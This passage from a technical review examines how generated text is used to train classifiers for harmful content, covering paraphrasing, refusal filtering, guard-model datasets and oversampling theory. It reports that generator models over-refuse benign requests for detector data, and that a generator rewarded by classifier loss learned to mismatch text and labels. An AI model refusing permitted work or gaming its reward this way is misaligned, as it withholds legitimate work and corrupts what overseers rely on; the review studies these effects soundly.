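| Real texts kept | Nostalgia, with generated texts | Speeches, real texts only | Speeches, with generated texts |
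|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.851 | 0.561 | 0.923 |
| 75 | 0.829 | 0.732 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.895 |
| 150 | – | 0.847 | 0.893 |
| All | 0.822 | 0.895 | – |

Without generated texts, F1 for nostalgia was 0.471 with 50 originals and 0.655 with 75. When generated texts were added, 75 originals were enough to match the full real set in both tasks, and Timoneda concludes that researchers can use the method confidently with at least that many. With 50 originals plus generated texts, scores were about 3% higher than with the full set. Timoneda attributes this excess to overfitting, caused by generated texts that are too similar, and suggests reporting a correspondingly lower score. The problem is expected to grow with fewer than 50 originals.

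But the result at 75 may be inflated too. The scores come from cross-validation, and the held-out parts apparently contained generated texts as well as real ones. If so, about two-thirds of the nostalgic test sentences were generated when 50 originals remained, and about half when 75 remained. In both tasks F1 falls as real texts replace generated ones, as expected if generated texts are easier to classify. A worse classifier could then match the full-set score because its test was easier. Ruling this out would require testing on real texts that had never appeared in a prompt. Also, neither category was rare by the standards of safety text.

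Giving a model examples can also narrow its output. Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* that the model may stick too closely to the examples' wording.

### Paraphrasing real examples

A paraphrase is given the same label as its original, which is safe only if the rewording keeps the content that justified the label. Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each, without instructing it to tone them down. The model refused 232 of the 70,041 requests. Linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which were which.

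After paraphrasing, 58.9% of the sentences rated derogatory were rated only informal or polite, and only 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still rated taboo. The ratings concern offensive language rather than meaning, so a politely reworded threat could still be a threat. But if a post counts as hate speech because of a slur, a paraphrase without the slur may have the wrong label.

Paraphrases can also stay too close to the original. Timoneda compared synthetic imputation with an older method that hides 40% of a text's words and has BERT fill the gaps. Starting from 50 original nostalgic texts, the older method scored an F1 of 0.982, compared with 0.822 for the full set of real texts. Its score was so high because the new texts closely resembled one another.

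In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple had experts write the first examples, including borderline ones, and used models to vary the concepts, phrasing and style. They treat the label on any generated text as weak until after cleaning.

### Fine-tuning a generator

An engineer with a labelled dataset can train the model that writes the examples. Ilin and colleagues first trained a small classifier and measured its loss on each training example. They dropped the 20% with the highest loss as probable errors and kept the remaining examples with above-average loss, which were difficult but learnable. They then fine-tuned a larger model on the examples they had kept, had it write 10,000 new ones and trained the classifier further on its output.

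F1 rose by 0.02 to 0.035 on three benchmarks. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts to a chatbot, F1 fell from 0.686 to 0.572, but PR-AUC rose from 0.737 to 0.783. The classifier therefore ranked prompts better and probably just needed a new classification threshold.

The team also tried rewarding the generator for examples that were hard to classify, using the classifier's loss as the reward. This loss is high when a text is subtle, but also when its label is wrong. Mismatching text and labels was easier than writing subtle text, so the generator produced unsafe text for safe labels and safe text for unsafe ones.

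### Why models refuse, and what that does to the sample

Developers teach language models to refuse by fine-tuning them on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models learn to associate refusal with the wording of those requests, including the harmless parts, and so also reject some benign requests. An engineer who needs examples for a detector may be refused too, because they have to ask for much the same text as someone who wants to misuse that text.

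Some models refuse far more often than others. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the share of prompts that gave usable text ranged from 12.3% to 99.2% across models. The most compliant model therefore supplied about a fifth of the dataset and the least compliant 2%, so the dataset's style depends heavily on which models complied.

Many refusals are also hard to spot. After a keyword filter removed the explicit ones, a second check marked another 8.6% of outputs as implicit refusals, such as texts that discussed hate speech in the abstract. If these stay in the training set under a harmful label, the classifier learns to treat disclaimers as a sign of harm. *SynthDetoxM* (2025), which built a dataset of toxic sentences and harmless rewrites, trained a separate classifier to find refusals.

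Refusals disproportionately remove the most extreme texts. The sentences that GPT-4o-mini declined to paraphrase for Ferrara and colleagues were extremely offensive. Softening also makes the sample milder, so a classifier trained on the remaining texts has too few of the worst cases to learn from.

Classifiers that read a chatbot's replies also need examples of refusals, and these can be scarce. An older model used to build the safety dataset *Aegis2.0* (2025) complied with so many harmful requests that the data had too few refusals, so the developers generated 5,200 examples of a model declining or redirecting a request.

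### Checking labels, removing duplicates and writing hard negatives

Researchers usually check a label by asking another model to judge the text. Zhang and colleagues labelled a text hateful if at least four of their six judges agreed. On existing posts with human labels, this rule found 91.8% of the hateful posts with a precision of 74.2%. Those figures and the reported accuracy imply that it also labelled about a quarter of the non-hateful posts as hateful.

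On 400 of the generated texts, the judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87% of the time. On the 281 texts where all three annotators gave the same answer, the judges agreed with them 98.2% of the time. Most of the judges' disagreements with the majority were therefore over texts on which the annotators also disagreed with each other.

One way to handle ambiguous texts is to discard them. For *LionGuard 2* (2025), a multilingual moderation model, dropping every text that the labelling models disagreed on gave better results than using the majority label. But labelling models probably disagree most about subtle harm and hard negatives, which a detector most needs to learn.

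Near-duplicates add little information and can leak into the test set. *LionGuard 2* found them by comparing embeddings, while *SingGuard-NSFA* used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how much two texts overlap. *SingGuard-NSFA* searched for duplicates separately among harmful and harmless texts, so a harmful text and a harmless one that closely resembles it both stay in the data. Keeping both is useful because the classifier has to learn what separates them.

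Generators can write such hard negatives on purpose. Each of the 74 models behind *SingGuard-NSFA* had to write its examples in pairs, one malicious request and one benign request with similar surface features. The labels of hard negatives need as much checking as those of harmful texts, because a request labeled benign that contains real attack instructions teaches the classifier to let them through.

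### HaloGuard 1.0, from policy to test

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) combines most of these steps. Astroware AI built this open-weight prompt classifier in versions with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The approach follows Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use written rules to guide the generation of training text.

The developers began with a policy of 2,940 subcategories. Of these, 2,416 cover 29 harmful areas and harmless topics related to them, and 524 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and education. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, these include fire investigation and fire-science teaching.

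A generator then wrote each harmful prompt together with a harmless twin, which kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but had a legitimate purpose, such as legal analysis, history or journalism. Both twins imitated the length and tone of real prompts from existing datasets. The developers also applied the same unusual formats and framings to both sides so that none of these would signal harm.

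Six quality gates followed:

1. A check that each label matches the text and its policy category.
2. A check that harmless texts contain no usable harmful instructions.
3. Filters for refusals and disclaimers.
4. A filter for empty or uninformative texts.
5. A model that compares each text with the policy and rewrites it if it has strayed.
6. An audit log of rejected and rewritten texts, with a flag on any label that a model could not justify.

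Translation into other languages caused further errors. An early version translated only the harmful prompts, and the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both the harmful prompts and their harmless twins, but refusals still removed 5–20% of the harmful records in a typical language. Label checking also failed in some languages. In a trial with Amharic, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 accurately translated harmful prompts, so the developers turned that check off for Amharic and several other African languages.

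The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records in 46 languages. Harmful prompts make up 35.0%, harmless prompts close to a harmful category 47.9%, and ordinary prompts 17.2%. All versions of one idea, including its twin and translations, go into the same part of the train-test split, which prevents the kind of leakage caused by running SMOTE before splitting.

Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller version had an average F1 of 90.9%, against 87.0% for the best of the other open models. Its lead was largest on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, whose training portions had supplied style models. Its average false positive rate was 4.3% and its average recall 90.5%. At these rates and a prevalence of 0.04%, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The larger version had an average F1 of 92.1%, but the report gives its false positive rate as 3.5% in one place and 4.7% in another.

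The developers reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's errors and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels in the benchmarks. They blamed wrong labels for 77% of the missed cases but only 3% of the false alarms. Correcting these labels raised the smaller version's F1 to 95.3%. But the developers judged the errors by their own policy and did not check for wrong labels among the answers counted as correct, so the corrected score is probably too high.

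False alarms were much more frequent in the developers' own multilingual test. The smaller version wrongly flagged 22% of harmless English prompts, 63% of those in Southeast Asian languages and 68% of those in Indic languages. The developers attribute the high Southeast Asian and Indic rates partly to a shortage of harmful training examples in those languages. Their breakdown of the data doesn't support this, because harmful prompts made up 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data and 28.7% of the Indic data, but only 26.7% of the data for European languages and Hebrew, where the false positive rate was 16%.

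### Do 74 generators help?

*HaloGuard 1.0* gets its variety from a detailed policy and real examples of style, whereas *SingGuard-NSFA* relies mainly on using many generators. After the second round of generation, the *SingGuard-NSFA* developers kept about 1,000 texts for each kind of risk, balanced across the 74 generators so that no single style dominated. One model then labelled every text, and the developers discarded those where its label differed from the generator's. After translation, a larger model labelled everything again. The final set contains 935,405 user requests in 133 languages, and slightly under half are malicious.

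The best detector's F1 fell from 97.0% on the developers' own benchmark to 91.3% on the requests from public datasets. The reported precision and recall imply that its false positive rate changed much more, rising from about 4% to 33%. The harmless requests in the second test come from security datasets and are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. But the first test was also unusually favourable, because the developers built it with nearly the same pipeline as the training data, and two of the seven models that voted on its labels had also checked the training labels.

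The developers did not train a detector on text from fewer generators, so their results don't show whether 74 work better than eight or one. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence, having found that removing any one of their eight models led to a 3–8% change in a measure of how well the texts covered the range of possible content. Each model therefore contributed something the others did not, though the least compliant ones could contribute only what they had agreed to write.

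## Which results about SMOTE carry over to generated text?

Most of the evidence on oversampling comes from SMOTE and related methods, which interpolate between existing examples of threats. A language model doesn't generate text this way, so the finding that oversampling mostly moves the cutoff may not apply to it. The theory in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (Xia and Klusowski, 2026) covers any method that adds examples to the rare class, so it offers a way to compare SMOTE with a language model.

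### One error bound for every oversampler

In transfer learning, a model trains on data from one distribution and is used on another. Here the training data are imbalanced, and the target is a hypothetical population with equally common classes and the same distribution of texts within each class. Oversampling methods estimate the distribution of the rare class, draw new examples from that estimate until the classes are about equal in size, and train a classifier on the real and new examples together. Copying draws from the real examples themselves, while SMOTE draws from the line segments between them.

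The excess risk is the amount by which the classifier's average loss on the balanced population exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Leaving out constant factors and smaller terms, Xia and Klusowski prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{excess risk} \lesssim \text{error of balanced training} + \mathrm{TV}(g,\, p_{\text{rare}}).$$

The first term is the error to expect from the same number of real texts drawn from the balanced population. The second is the additional error from drawing rare-class examples from the oversampler's distribution, $g$, instead of the true class-conditional distribution, $p_{\text{rare}}$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $g$ and $p_{\text{rare}}$ give to any set of texts. If 40% of real threats use coded wording and only 5% of generated ones do, the distance is at least 0.35.

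This general bound is useless for copying and SMOTE on continuous data, where the distance is always 1, so Xia and Klusowski analysed these two methods separately. Up to logarithmic factors, copying is no worse than training on a balanced sample twice as large as the set of rare examples. For the training set of 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages, copying therefore has a guarantee similar to that for 200 real texts, half of them threats.

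SMOTE's bound is the same plus an extra amount that includes a term proportional to $(k/n)^{1/d}$ for $n$ rare examples, $k$ neighbours and $d$ features. The distance between neighbouring examples shrinks at roughly this rate as a sample grows, and that distance limits how far a synthetic point can be from a real one. The table gives the term for five neighbours.

| Features | 100 rare examples | 10,000 rare examples |
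|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 768 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

With $d$ features, halving the term takes $2^d$ times as many examples, which is four times as many for two features and 1,024 times as many for ten. Ordinary sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it would fall tenfold between the two columns.

Comparing upper bounds on error can't prove that SMOTE is worse than copying, because the true errors may lie far below both bounds. SMOTE's bound also contains a factor of $5^d$, which makes it too loose to be informative for vectors with as many dimensions as an embedding. It also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the input, which rules out decision trees. *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (Ahmad, Kalan and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound with a similar dependence on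 dimension under different assumptions.

In *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove that SMOTE shifts the average loss on the rare class by at least an amount of order $(k/n)^{1/d}$, provided the effects of the individual interpolations don't cancel out. Xia and Klusowski also ran simulations with logistic regression on two classes with bell-shaped distributions. SMOTE had a higher excess risk than copying in nearly all of them, and the gap grew with the number of features. On news texts, however, Avela and Ilmonen found that the two methods performed almost equally well. They evaluated the classifiers' decisions, whereas excess risk also penalises poor probability estimates.

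The dimension term comes from SMOTE's interpolation, so it doesn't carry over to text written by a language model. The gap between the threats a model writes and those people write takes its place.

### Prior shift and generator shift

Xia and Klusowski also work out what a classifier would learn from unlimited data of this kind. If oversampling has balanced the classes exactly, and a share $\lambda$ of the rare-class training examples is real, their formula rearranges to

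$$\text{odds}(x) = \frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{rare}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g(x)}{p_{\text{other}}(x)}.$$

With 100 real threats and 9,800 generated ones, $\lambda$ is about 1%, so the classifier learns what a threat is almost entirely from the generated examples.

Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, split the effect of the added examples into two parts. Compared with training on the original data, the log-odds of a text change by

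$$\underbrace{\log\frac{1}{\lambda}}_{\text{prior shift}} + \underbrace{\log\!\left[\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{g(x)}{p_{\text{rare}}(x)}\right]}_{\text{generator shift}}.$$

The prior shift is the same for every text. Any rebalancing causes it, and applying the prior-correction formula or moving the threshold removes it. The generator shift varies from text to text, and it is zero everywhere only if the generator's distribution $g$ matches the real distribution of rare texts, $p_{\text{rare}}$. When nearly all the rare examples are generated, this shift is close to the logarithm of $g(x)/p_{\text{rare}}(x)$.

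No threshold removes the generator shift, because a threshold treats all texts with the same score alike, and two such texts may need different corrections. Platt scaling and isotonic regression usually fail for the same reason. Hassanat and colleagues checked this on tabular data by giving each logistic regression model trained on oversampled data the best possible constant correction. After this correction, 86% of the models still had a higher calibration error than the untreated baseline, and the typical remaining error was four to five times that of class weighting.

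Neither team tested language models, so applying the formula to them is an inference, but a small one, because the algebra holds whatever produces $g$. An important difference is that SMOTE's distribution converges to the real one as the rare class grows, according to a proof by Sakho and colleagues that Hassanat and colleagues cite. This helps explain why SMOTE so often leaves the ranking almost unchanged. The distribution of texts from a language model with a fixed prompt has no such tendency, so those texts could change the ranking a lot, for better or worse.

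A made-up example shows how. Suppose a classifier sees only whether a message uses coded or plain wording.

| | Coded wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats | 40% | 60% |
| Share of generated threats | 5% | 95% |
| Share of harmless messages | 10% | 90% |
| Likelihood ratio with real threats | 4 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood ratio with generated threats | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Generator shift in log-odds | −2.08 | +0.46 |

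The likelihood ratio of a type of wording is its share among threats divided by its share among harmless messages. Coded wording is a sign of a threat, but a classifier whose training threats are all generated treats it as a sign of harmlessness and ranks plain messages higher. Counting ties as half, its ROC-AUC on real messages is 0.35, which is worse than guessing, instead of 0.65. If the test set also contained generated threats, the classifier would score 0.53, which would not reveal that it ranks real messages backwards.

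Moving the threshold doesn't help. The classifier trained on real threats can flag just the coded messages, which gives 40% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The other classifier can only flag just the plain messages, which gives 60% recall and a 90% false positive rate, or flag everything or nothing. A real classifier weighs many features at once, so an error this large on one feature might not reverse the whole ranking.

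Keeping a larger share of real examples helps. In this example, the order is right whenever coded wording makes up more than 10% of the rare-class training texts, which requires at least one in seven of those texts to be a real threat. With 100 real threats, the share of coded wording is 5.4% if 9,800 generated ones are added and 10.8% if 500 are added. Generating enough text to balance the classes can therefore do more harm than generating a few hundred examples and correcting the remaining imbalance with a class weight.

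Another option is to train on the original data without generating any examples, then apply the prior correction. Xia and Klusowski recommend considering this for text and images, where a good generator is hard to build. Its error guarantee is weaker than that of rebalancing by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the rare class's share of the training data. That factor is 10 if the share is 1% and 50 if it is 0.04%. But this again compares guarantees rather than measured errors, and strong classifiers showed little or no such penalty in the benchmarks on tabular data.

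### What a language model adds

Hassanat and colleagues argue that an oversampler whose only input is the training sample can't improve on a class weight or a moved threshold, because it only re-expresses what the sample already contains. This held in their tests when they trained more powerful generators (variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and a diffusion model) on the same tables. On a dataset with well-separated classes, the best of these reached an F1 of 0.948, against 0.950 for a class weight. Hassanat and colleagues make an exception for generators that bring in real information about the rare class from elsewhere, such as auxiliary data.

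A pretrained language model plausibly qualifies, though they don't discuss one. It was trained on far more threats, slang and insults than a training set of a hundred examples contains. A wording that occurs in 1% of real threats is missing from a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time. When it is missing, neither copying nor SMOTE can supply it, but a language model may generate it without being asked for it.

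*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) tests whether generated data helps without this outside knowledge. In its image experiments, each generator learned only from the classifier's training set, and adding generated images sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The generated images helped most when classifiers could detect little difference between them and real images, and the classifier trained only on real images still had room to improve. When the detected difference was large, they helped little or did harm.

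Together with the bounds, this suggests that generated threats should help most when there are very few real ones, and could hurt detection once there are thousands of real ones. The error from copying shrinks as real examples accumulate, but the gap between real text and the output of a generator with a fixed prompt stays the same.

Total variation distance is too crude a measure to locate that point. If a detector can tell real threats from generated ones 90% of the time in an equal mix, the distance is at least 0.8. With its constants restored, Xia and Klusowski's bound for cross-entropy loss is uninformative above a distance of 0.25, because it then exceeds the largest possible loss. But many of the features such a detector uses, such as punctuation, might hardly matter for recognising threats if harmless training messages had them too. A useful theory has to measure the differences between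 real and generated threats that affect the classifier.

### A scaling law, if the bias vanishes

Nakada, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Synthetic Oversampling and Augmentation*, do this by comparing the average loss on generated and real examples. Let $B$ stand for how strongly the difference pulls the classifier's parameters away from their best values. Their procedure balances the classes with generated examples, then adds $N$ more to each class and gives this extra set a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For two classes, leaving out constants and a higher-order bias term, the excess risk scales as

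$$\big[(1-\alpha)\rho + \alpha\big]B^2 + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n_{\text{common}}} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{rare}}}{n_{\text{common}}}.$$

Generating more text shrinks only the last term. With 100 threats and 9,900 harmless messages, $\rho$ is 0.99, so nearly all of the bias remains whatever the value of $\alpha$. If $B$ were 0.1 and $\alpha$ were 1/3, the first term would be about 0.01 and the second about 0.00004. A slightly more realistic generator would then help far more than another million generated threats, which would achieve almost nothing.

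The law also favours generated text in one respect, because the number of real threats appears only in $\rho$. If the bias is negligible, 100 real threats and a good generator are about as useful as 9,900 real threats, whereas copying the 100 adds no information.

The result depends on that condition. Nakada and colleagues assume that the bias vanishes as the amount of data grows. To support this, they prove that there exists a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, whose output approaches the true distribution exponentially fast as the number of examples in its prompt increases. However, this transformer already holds a finite list of possible subjects and labelling rules, including the true ones, and needs the examples only to identify which apply. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model.

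For harmful text, the assumption looks doubtful. A model may recognise from five examples exactly what kind of threat an engineer wants and still write a milder one, because its developers trained it to. Adding examples to the prompt improves recognition but doesn't undo that training. *ToxiGAN* (2026), a study of generated toxic text, reports that GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 were reluctant or unable to write explicitly toxic content despite prompt engineering.

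Nakada and colleagues used tabular data rather than text, so their experiments don't settle the question. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to write table rows as sentences, then trained XGBoost on the output. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss (lower is better), with both classes weighted equally, for 100 rare examples and 600 common ones.

| Dataset | Untreated | Copying | SMOTE | Generated rare rows | Plus 600 generated rows per class |
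|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1.357 | 1.330 | 1.222 | 0.738 | 0.673 |
| Gender from facial features | 0.147 | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Hospital readmission | 1.897 | 1.827 | 1.807 | 1.084 | 0.942 |
| Income | 1.149 | 1.080 | 1.036 | 0.604 | 0.557 |

The generated rows easily outperform copying and SMOTE, but the comparison is unfair. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on all the training data, about 34,000 people in the income dataset, while copying and SMOTE used only the 100 rare examples. The generated rows could therefore reflect thousands of rare cases that the other methods lacked. This is a kind of outside knowledge, but an engineer who had those cases would simply train on them.

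The losses are also unusually high. Predicting 50% for everyone would give a loss of 0.693, which is lower than 12 of the 20 results in the table. Most of these classifiers were badly overconfident, and some of the gain may come from less extreme probabilities rather than better ranking. The main comparison includes neither a prior correction nor recalibration.

### Can the common class reveal the generator's bias?

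Lyu and colleagues don't assume that the bias vanishes. They try to estimate it on the common class, where real examples are plentiful, and subtract it from the rare class. Their method:

1. splits the common class into a generation set, about as large as the rare class, and a correction set;
2. uses the same kind of generator to create common-class examples from the generation set;
3. measures how much the classifier's average loss on the correction set differs from its loss on these generated examples;
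4. adds that difference to the average loss on the generated rare-class examples during training.

$\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{common}}$ are the average loss on real examples minus the average loss on generated ones in each class. The correction changes the error in the training objective from an amount proportional to $\Delta_{\text{rare}}$ to one proportional to $\Delta_{\text{common}} - \Delta_{\text{rare}}$. The corrected error is zero if the generator's mistakes change the average loss equally in both classes, even if those mistakes are large. More data doesn't remove any remaining difference. Xia and Klusowski criticised an earlier version of the theory for a bias term that never vanishes, and the revised version still has one, though it is a different quantity.

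Lyu and colleagues tested the correction on heart ultrasound images, of which 14% showed severe dysfunction. A neural network turned each image into 512 numbers, and SMOTE created new points from these. With ordinary SMOTE, the correction made no clear difference (the loss was 0.572 with it and 0.571 without). They then distorted SMOTE by pulling its points toward the centre of their class. Under the strongest distortion, the correction lowered the loss from 0.582 to 0.563 and helped in all 20 random splits of the data. But they applied the same distortion to both classes, as the method assumes.

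Harmful text is unlikely to meet that assumption. Training a model to refuse could distort the threats it writes, but there is no comparable reason to expect distortion in its recipes or coding questions. If it writes harmless text faithfully, $\Delta_{\text{common}}$ is zero and the correction does nothing. The two classes may also come from different generators. Ilin and colleagues used censored models to write safe queries and uncensored ones to write unsafe queries, so the bias measured on safe text would not be that of the models that wrote the unsafe text.

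A shared distortion isn't enough either. In the coded wording example, suppose the model uses coded wording an eighth as often as people do in both classes, so that it appears in 5% of generated threats and 1.25% of generated harmless messages. The corrected objective then gives likelihood ratios of 0.27 for coded wording and 1.17 for plain, compared with 0.5 and 1.06 without the correction. The uncorrected ratios already wrongly rank plain wording as the stronger sign of a threat, and the correction widens the gap.

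The reason is that coded wording raises the loss on harmless messages but lowers it on threats, so leaving it out has opposite effects in the two classes. The correction would restore the right order here only if the model put coded wording in more than 15% of harmless messages, although the true share is 10%. Lyu and colleagues illustrate their assumption with a case in which the classes are mirror images and the generator pulls both toward the middle, making each look more like the other. Safety training more plausibly makes threats milder without making harmless text more threatening.

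If a generator's distortion affects both classes in the same proportion, a simpler remedy is to train on generated text for both classes. The likelihood ratio for coded wording is then 5% divided by 1.25%, which gives the correct value of 4. This supports using harmless twins as in *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose generator wrote both sides of each pair. Generating both classes doesn't help with distortions that affect only the harmful one.

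Those call for a direct comparison of real and generated examples of the rare class. *RAG-VisualRec* (2025), a project on recommender systems, trains a classifier to tell human-written plots from generated ones and weights each generated text by the odds that it is human-written, keeping the weights within fixed limits. Engineers could adapt this method. In the coded-wording example, the ideal weights would be 8 for coded threats and 0.63 for plain ones, which would restore the true shares of 40% and 60%. Estimating such weights requires real threats, however, and weighting cannot add a kind of threat that the generator never writes.

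## Which method does best on the same text data?

In theory, generated text should help most when there are very few real examples. Experiments comparing the same classifier trained on the same real texts, with and without generated ones, mostly fit this prediction. But copying or lightly editing the real texts often works about as well, and some of the published gains depend on a few test messages.

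### When every class is small

*Fine-tuned generative LLM oversampling can improve performance over traditional techniques* (Cloutier and Japkowicz, 2023) reported an early success on text with several classes of unequal size. *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Schindler and Ruz, 2026) gives that result as an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for SMOTE. Later comparisons with SMOTE have found much smaller differences, or none.

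Some early gains from text augmentation arose because the baseline classifiers had not trained for long enough. Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024) showed this in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario* by fine-tuning BERT on five tasks with only about 10 or 20 real texts in total, split evenly between the classes. They first trained the baseline for longer and tuned its learning rate. On a set of short voice commands, this alone gave a score of 66.8, compared with 48.6 in earlier papers.

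Piedboeuf and Langlais added ten texts for every real one. With 10 real texts, the average score over the five tasks was 51.1 without augmentation, 51.0 with plain copies and 50.9 with Easy Data Augmentation. Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, scored 48.8. They conclude that simple edits helped in earlier studies only because they made up for poor fine-tuning. Adding new texts that GPT-3.5 wrote from three examples raised the average to 60.7, but adding the same number of real texts raised it to 66.1.

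However, GPT-3.5's examples lowered accuracy in recognising ironic tweets, from 54.1% to 49.2% with 10 real tweets and from 61.9% to 53.6% with 20. Irony, like a veiled threat, often depends on context outside the wording, so this failure may be more relevant to safety text than the successes on film reviews and voice commands.

Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, examined when language models stop being worth their cost. They fine-tuned small classifiers 267,300 times, using 5 to 100 real texts per class from six datasets of news, reviews and user requests. In most settings, paraphrasing the texts with GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 gave results that did not differ significantly from those of an older method, in which BERT inserts words into the texts. When the paraphrases did help, the gain was largest with 5 to 20 real texts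 per class. The difference between the two methods was also smaller for RoBERTa, the most accurate of the three classifiers in about 80% of cases.

Schindler and Ruz found the same decline with newer models. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three times as many texts as they needed, converted every text to an embedding, and kept the generated texts closest to real examples of their class. They then trained linear classifiers on the embeddings, giving closer generated texts more weight. They used seven datasets, with 10, 25 or 50 real texts per class.

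On average, this method, called geometric filtering, beat SMOTE by 2.61 points of macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over all classes), with a 95% interval from 1.98 to 3.25. Adding no examples also beat SMOTE, by 0.64 points, so geometric filtering's gain over the original data was about 2 points. Its advantage over SMOTE fell from 4.89 points with 10 real texts per class to 2.17 with 25 and 0.76 with 50. Results with four other language models were similar.

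Most of the gain seems to come from the generated text rather than the filter. In a side experiment, keeping the better half of the candidates beat SMOTE by 2.74 points, while keeping all of them beat it by 2.22. When Schindler and Ruz applied the method to finding names in sentences, unfiltered text added 8.40 points to the baseline and the filter added another 0.86, a gain that was not statistically significant.

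The filter favours generated texts that resemble the real examples, so it may discard kinds of threat missing from those examples, which is a drawback for rare categories. Schindler and Ruz saw a version of this problem when stricter filters did worse, partly because they removed too much variety.

### An imbalanced benchmark

Those three studies used classes of equal size, so they tested scarcity of data rather than imbalance. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) compared 11 augmentation methods on seven datasets, some of them highly imbalanced. One method, EmbSMOTE, interpolates between the embeddings of two texts from the same class, as SMOTE does, and then replaces the new point with the nearest real text of that class. EmbSMOTE therefore creates no new text and only chooses which training texts to copy.

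The most imbalanced dataset contains online comments labeled with 28 emotions. The largest class had more than 500 times as many training texts as the smallest, which had as few as three. Inoshita started with 5,000 real texts, used each method to add about 5,000 more, and fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five times per method.

EmbSMOTE had the highest macro-F1, at 0.292. Back-translation and Easy Data Augmentation both scored 0.277, and the six established methods that used Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.203 and 0.257. Inoshita concludes that generated texts stray from their class, which copies can't do. But replacing Llama with Qwen3 8B raised the score of one of the six methods from 0.229 to 0.281, which was no longer significantly below EmbSMOTE's. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so a stronger one might do better still.

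Inoshita's unaugmented baseline may simply have needed more training, as in the experiments by Piedboeuf and Langlais. Inserting random punctuation marks into the real texts raised macro-F1 from 0.182 to 0.284, even though it can't teach a classifier anything about emotions. Every classifier trained for three passes through its data, so doubling the data also doubled the number of training steps. Inoshita did not test longer training, random copying or class weights, so the benchmark ranks the augmentation methods but doesn't show that any of them is necessary.

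Copying's advantage came from emotions with 20 to 250 training texts. For six of the rarest emotions, including grief and relief, F1 was zero in every run with copying or simple edits. Two of the generation methods sometimes scored between 0.07 and 0.33 on these classes. Those scores are poor, but they are relevant to safety work, which often starts with only a dozen known examples of a category.

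Inoshita also varied the amount of real text, using a version of the data with 13 emotions. With 1,000 training texts, the best generation method scored 0.200 and EmbSMOTE scored 0.184, but each score had a standard deviation of about 0.025 between runs. With 5,000 texts, the same generation method scored 0.521, clearly below EmbSMOTE's 0.597.

### Hate speech

Harmful categories are a harder test for generated text, because safety training makes many models less likely to write harmful examples. *ToxiGAN* covers four datasets of posts from Twitter, Gab, Reddit and the chat platform Discord. The researchers kept half of the labelled training data and replaced the rest with copies, edited examples or generated text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and averaged the results of five runs. The smallest category, discriminatory messages on Discord, had 145 examples among about 82,600 messages,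 which leaves roughly 58 for training and 15 for testing.

The main measure was hate-F1, the average F1 over the harmful categories. The table gives its average over the four datasets.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the real data | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Plus copies | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Plus Easy Data Augmentation | 45.4 | 47.0 |
| Plus back-translation | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Plus paraphrases by T5, a small older model | 45.3 | 47.3 |
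| Plus text by Mistral 7B, from five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| Plus text by GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| Plus text by GPT-4.1 | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Plus text by ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Plus the other half of the real data | 46.4 | 48.8 |

No language model used on its own beat back-translation with BERT, and only Mistral did with RoBERTa, by less than a point. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. Even restoring all the real data raised hate-F1 by only 2.4 points, so no method had much room to outperform the others.

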